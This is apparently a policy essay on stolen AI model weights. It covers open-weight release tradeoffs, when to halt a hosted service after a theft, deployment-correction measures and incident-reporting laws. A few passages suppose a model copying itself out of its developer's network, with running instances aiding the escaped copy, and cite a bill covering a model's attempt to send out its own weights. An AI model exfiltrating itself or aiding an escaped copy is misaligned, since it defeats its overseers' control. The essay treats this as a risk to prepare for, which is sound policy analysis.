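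Publishing a model's weights helps defenders more in cybersecurity than in biology. A model that finds software flaws also helps the software's owners fix them, so releasing it helps both attackers and defenders. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen gives the public much less protection in return, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than getting instructions from the model. An open-weight policy could reasonably treat the two abilities differently, although a developer that publishes a model with both abilities releases them together.

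A developer that wrongly holds back a safe model can publish it six months later, but one that wrongly publishes a dangerous model cannot take it back. This favours a delay for testing over a permanent ban. Testers would have to remove the model's refusals and fine-tune it as an attacker would, since testing it with its refusals intact would show little about what users could do with the files.

According to Lieu's office, an executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before wider release. This voluntary scheme allows time for testing, but it is unlikely to bind a Chinese developer, and the strongest open-weight models in 2026 have mostly been Chinese. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, therefore prefers to restrict China's access to advanced chips. That would slow the training of models whose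 release the US government cannot prevent, but it would do nothing about the models that Chinese companies have already published.

### A stolen copy and a service that defenders use

The decision is hardest when a stolen closed model is also useful. Suppose a criminal group copies the weights of a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, while thousands of security teams use the developer's hosted version to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Officials can close the hosted service within hours, but they cannot find the group's server.

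The effect of a halt depends on who has a copy.

| Situation | What a halt takes from attackers | What a halt takes from defenders | If the service stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside copy | All further use of the model; they keep what it has already written | All further use of the model | Attackers must get past the developer's safeguards |
| One criminal holder | Nothing from the thief; other people who misuse the service lose it | All further use, while the thief continues | Defenders can look for the same flaws with more computing power |
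| A state holder | Nothing from the state, which can probably afford many servers | All further use, against a well-equipped opponent | Defenders keep a tool as good as the state's stolen one |
| A public leak | Very little from anyone with suitable hardware; others lose easy access until a host offers the model | Easy access, especially for hospitals and small firms that cannot run the model themselves | Serious attackers use the leaked copy, which they can strip of its refusals |

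The case for a halt is strongest when no outside copy exists. Even then, officials have to compare the model with others that attackers could use, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. Once a thief has the weights, the only attackers a halt stops are those without a copy, who were using a monitored service with safeguards. After a public leak, most determined attackers no longer need that service, and closing it mainly hurts defenders.

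Officials might still want to briefly halt the developer's own copies after a theft. The thief may still be inside the developer's network and able to steal the next version, or the model may have copied itself out, and the instances still running could be helping the escaped copy. A pause of a day or two would let engineers check both possibilities, but a halt of several weeks would need a different justification.

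The size of the developer's fleet gives defenders an advantage. A server like the one that could run Mistral Large 4 can finish about 170 long agent tasks a day. If one such task is enough to search a program for serious flaws, a thief with one server would need about six days to search 1,000 programs. If the developer had 1,000 similar servers and gave defenders 1 percent of them, the defenders would finish the same search in about 14 hours.

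But defenders still have to fix the flaws that a search finds. If organisations take 60 days to install a fix, the thief could exploit the last flaw it found for around 54 days. Giving the defenders ten more servers would save them about seven hours, while halving the time to install fixes would save 30 days. The thief also needs only one flaw that somebody has not fixed. Keeping the service open is therefore useful mainly if defenders can act on the results quickly.

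If the danger is help with a pathogen, defenders gain much less from continued access. Closing the service still would not affect the thief, but defenders would lose less. In either case, it may be better to disable the dangerous ability on the official service and leave the rest running.

### Responses after a theft

Unlike most victims of theft, the developer still has an exact copy of what the thief took. Its staff can run the model without safeguards, ask it to attack widely used software, and see which flaws it finds. Results will vary between runs, but the flaws it finds repeatedly are the ones the thief is most likely to find too. The developer can then warn the software makers and the organisations that depend on the software, beginning with critical services such as hospitals and power companies.

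A similar case occurred in 2017 with EternalBlue, a stolen exploit for Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency had built. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March. An anonymous group published the exploit a month later, and on 12 May the WannaCry attack used it to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting about a third of hospital trusts in England. Because of the warning, users had almost two months to install the fix, which protected those who did. The attack still spread widely because many organisations had not installed the fix or ran versions of Windows too old to receive it at first.

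A stolen model is worse than a stolen exploit because it can keep finding new flaws. Defenders would therefore need continuing access to the same model, not a single list of fixes. After a theft, a government could give access only to approved organisations, as happened when Mythos 5 came back in June, but it should prepare the list of organisations beforehand. Otherwise large companies with contacts in Washington would get access first, and a small water utility might wait weeks.

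Warnings can make it harder to trace the thief. Investigators would want to compare the developer's logs with cloud companies' records and send the model's secret fingerprint questions to suspicious services, but a thief who learns about the investigation can move the files or stop selling access. Closing the official service would also alert the thief, because a sudden shutdown makes the news within minutes. Officials could leave the service open for a few days while investigators work, but only if the delay would not cause more harm to the likely victims. Privately warning a small number of targets is a reasonable compromise, although telling more people makes a leak more likely.

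Developers can also restrict the official service without closing it. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", whose measures depend on how severe and immediate the risk is. The idea comes from *Deployment Corrections*, the 2023 plan by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, and the bill probably borrowed its phrase from there. They set out a range of responses that a developer should prepare before an incident:

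- Block particular users, or allow only approved ones.
- Limit how often people can use the model.
- Disable a capability or feature, such as internet access.
- Prohibit certain uses.
- Shut the model down.

Under the bill, this framework would apply when there was evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident, but the Secretary could issue an emergency order only after an incident had occurred. A company might therefore have to be able to slow its model after a warning, even though no official could yet order it to do so.

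After a theft, restrictions on the official service prevent other attackers from getting the same help there while defenders keep using it, but they don't affect the thief. For example, the developer could limit advanced cyber features to security teams whose identity it has checked, and reduce the number of requests everyone else can make. These limits mainly hurt honest users whom the developer has not checked. Hugging Face was one of these in July, so any list of approved users needs a way to add a victim within hours.

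### Who must learn about stolen weights

Others can warn targets and trace the thief only if the developer reports the theft. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Unauthorised access to model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign government could therefore steal a company's best model, and the company would have no duty to report it under this provision until someone was hurt. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

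New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the legislature's original text, the theft of weights was reportable if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 brought the law close to SB 53 and probably added that law's condition that the theft result in death or injury. Developers have 72 hours to report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

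Three federal bills would require a report when a model's weights are stolen. Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, covers theft, attempted theft that had a credible chance of success, and any attempt by a model, except during a test, to send out its own weights. The FRONTIER Act covers accessing, modifying or removing a frontier model's weights without authorisation. The Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would apply similar rules to companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department. None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026.

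In the EU, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The voluntary code of practice for those providers sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of model weights.

| Law or proposal | Must a developer report theft that has hurt nobody? | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
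| SB 53 | No, unless it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if the risk is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if the risk is imminent |
| RAISE Act | Probably not | New York Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days; sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing |
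| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; police if the risk is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours for the police |
| Military AI Act | Yes, if it is a Defense Department contractor | Defense Department | 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, if a person stole the weights | Secretary of Homeland Security | 15 days for incidents that count |
| EU code of practice | Yes | AI Office | 5 days |

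The deadlines run from when the developer learns of the theft or has good reason to believe it happened, so an unnoticed theft triggers no deadline. A thief can send the file elsewhere within hours, so even a prompt report comes too late to contain it. Reports are still useful because they let officials warn targets and start tracing the thief while cloud companies have their records.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Secretary to inform congressional leaders within 48 hours if a report involved an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. The Secretary could also share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, but would not have to. The government could use the information to respond to a risk, but not to regulate or prosecute the company that reported it, which should encourage honest reports. It could penalise a company up to $2 million a day for failing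 to report.

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review every report from a developer, but not to act on it. Members of the public could report incidents in confidence, so an employee could reveal a theft that the company had hidden. The bill would replace state rules on incident reporting, according to Transformer. For stolen weights, this would improve on SB 53, because the federal reporting duty would apply before anyone was hurt.

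The Senate bill does the most to get reports to people who could act on them. The Defense Department would have to pass them to the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and to Cyber Command, which have the skills to look for a copy on a foreign network. The department would also have to tell the Armed Services committees within seven days. But the bill covers only the department's suppliers, so it might not cover a theft from Anthropic if the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company stands.

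SB 53 allows California to pass reports to the federal government, but the state's Office of Emergency Services has no special power to search for a stolen model. A legislature could improve any of these laws without giving officials new power to halt anything. It could require whoever receives a report to immediately ask cloud companies to preserve records that might identify the thief, and to decide within a day whether to warn likely targets.
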